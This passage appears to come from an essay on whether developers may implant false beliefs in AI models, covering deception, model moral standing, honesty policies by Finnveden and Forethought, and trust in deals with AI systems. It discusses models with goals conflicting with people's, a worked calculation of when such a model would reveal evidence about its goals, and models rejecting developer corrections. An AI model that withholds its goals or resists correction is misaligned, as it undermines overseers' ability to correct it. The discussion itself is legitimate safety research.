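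A chatbot with an implanted belief could also mislead users directly by telling them its answers don't influence them. The European Commission says that a chatbot's incidental false statements may not count as deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. This seems unlikely to excuse a false statement that the provider deliberately trained the chatbot to believe.

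### Whether anyone deceives the system

Definitions of deception vary, but Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that it involves intending to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false.

A system can plan in an edited model without believing that the model is accurate. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge would bear on a windless day while knowing that the day will be windy. Similarly, Holtman's planner calculates what would happen if its stop button had no effect, while its learned model can remain accurate. A click predictor may rely on a false assumption and have no separate, accurate model, but it probably has no beliefs and so can't be deceived.

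Fine-tuning a language model on false documents fits the description much better. The designers know that the claim is false, want the model to accept it, and make the documents resemble ordinary text. They might argue that training creates a model rather than misleading an existing one. That argument is more convincing for initial training than for later fine-tuning, which can replace something the model already had right. Language models may also have no real beliefs and only write as if they did.

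In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden writes that developers should train a model to hold a false belief only where it would be acceptable to tell the model the same falsehood. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which builds on his proposals, tentatively suggests a similar rule but leaves the question unresolved. It raises the concern that a model may not be able to reason normally about an artificially inserted belief.

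### If the system has moral standing

A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. If language models have moral standing, deceiving them could wrong them, just as lying to a person can wrong that person even if no other harm follows. It might be especially bad to make a model that cared about its users believe that its answers affect nobody. The model would keep affecting users but could not be careful about how it did so, so its developers would have involved it in harm it would have wanted to prevent.

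Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that Claude has moral standing. In its constitution, it says it is uncertain whether Claude has wellbeing and cares about being honest with Claude. It doesn't promise never to mislead Claude, because it has to balance honesty against other needs, such as testing Claude in invented situations that would be dangerous to create for real. It commits more firmly to preserving the weights of models it has deployed, except in extreme cases, and to interviewing models when it retires them.

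Anthropic hopes that future models will see the constitution as "an honest and sincere attempt to help Claude understand its situation". Training Claude to believe it has no influence on users would conflict with that aim.

One reply is that nobody knows whether today's language models have moral standing, and a click predictor almost certainly doesn't. A small chance of wronging the model might be acceptable if its false belief protected millions of people from manipulation.

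Deception might be justified even if models have moral standing. Finnveden thinks developers may mislead models about the safety measures around them if they otherwise try to treat the models well, for example by offering compensation and negotiating honestly. He suggests telling some copies of a model about the deception and letting them object, but admits that one copy may not be happy for another to represent it. A false belief about influence is also meant to protect people, but from manipulation rather than from a model escaping control.

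Finnveden also suggests telling a model that some of what it has read about a subject is false, without saying which parts. He does not consider this deceptive, and he thinks the resulting uncertainty would provide most of the benefit in the cases he discusses. It would help less to prevent manipulation, because manipulation can be worth trying even when success is uncertain.

Developers could tell the model the truth about its influence and ask it to judge its answers as if they couldn't change anyone's lasting preferences. The protection would then depend on the model's willingness to follow that instruction.

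### If the system stops trusting its developers

The argument from trust applies to any system that uses what it knows about its developers to decide whether to believe them, whether or not the system has moral standing. Finnveden writes about future AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Developers might want to offer such a system something it values in return for evidence about its goals or help with safety research. The system would have to believe that they would keep their promise, which would be hard for it to judge because they control so much of what it sees and remembers.

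Suppose a system gains 10 points if an offer is genuine, but loses 4 points by revealing the evidence, whether or not the developers honor the offer. It should accept if it estimates more than a 40% chance that the offer is genuine. Suppose it bases this estimate on how often its developers have told it the truth about its situation. If three of the last ten things they told it were false, it estimates a 70% chance and accepts. If seven were false, it estimates a 30% chance and refuses, even if this offer is genuine.

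A model built to believe it has no influence on users could discover from their replies that it does, and later models could learn of the method from reports in their training data. A model that learned it had been given a false belief might also doubt true statements, such as its developers' explanation of why it should let them switch it off.

Developers could reply that they already test models with false scenarios, so one more falsehood would make little difference. Finnveden accepts that such tests are valuable and proposes three policies that still allow them. Developers would never deceive models about deals, or about situations that closely resemble deals. They would choose a string of text and tell a model only the truth whenever that string was present. They would also compensate models for harm they suffered from helping people, especially if the models had been deceived. Under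 these policies, a company might be able to implant a false belief about users without making its offers less credible.

It may be hard to keep a model's false belief about its influence on users from affecting deals with the model. Suppose a company offers a model something in return for an honest account of how it has manipulated people. A model that believed it had no influence might sincerely say that it had never manipulated anyone, even if it had. It also couldn't judge what it might lose by accepting the deal, because it wouldn't know that it had anything to reveal.

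Forethought suggests that companies reserve a pair of tags for statements they guarantee are honest. Suppose a model asked whether its answers affected users, and the company wanted to reply between those tags. Telling the truth could undo the protection that the false belief provides, lying would break the policy, and refusing to answer might reveal that something was wrong.

The models that Slocum and colleagues tested usually kept their implanted beliefs when challenged. Training that makes a false belief strong enough to protect users could therefore also make a model reject a correction from its developers, even one between honesty tags. That is a reason to change the objective or the planning model instead, because neither change requires the system to believe anything false.
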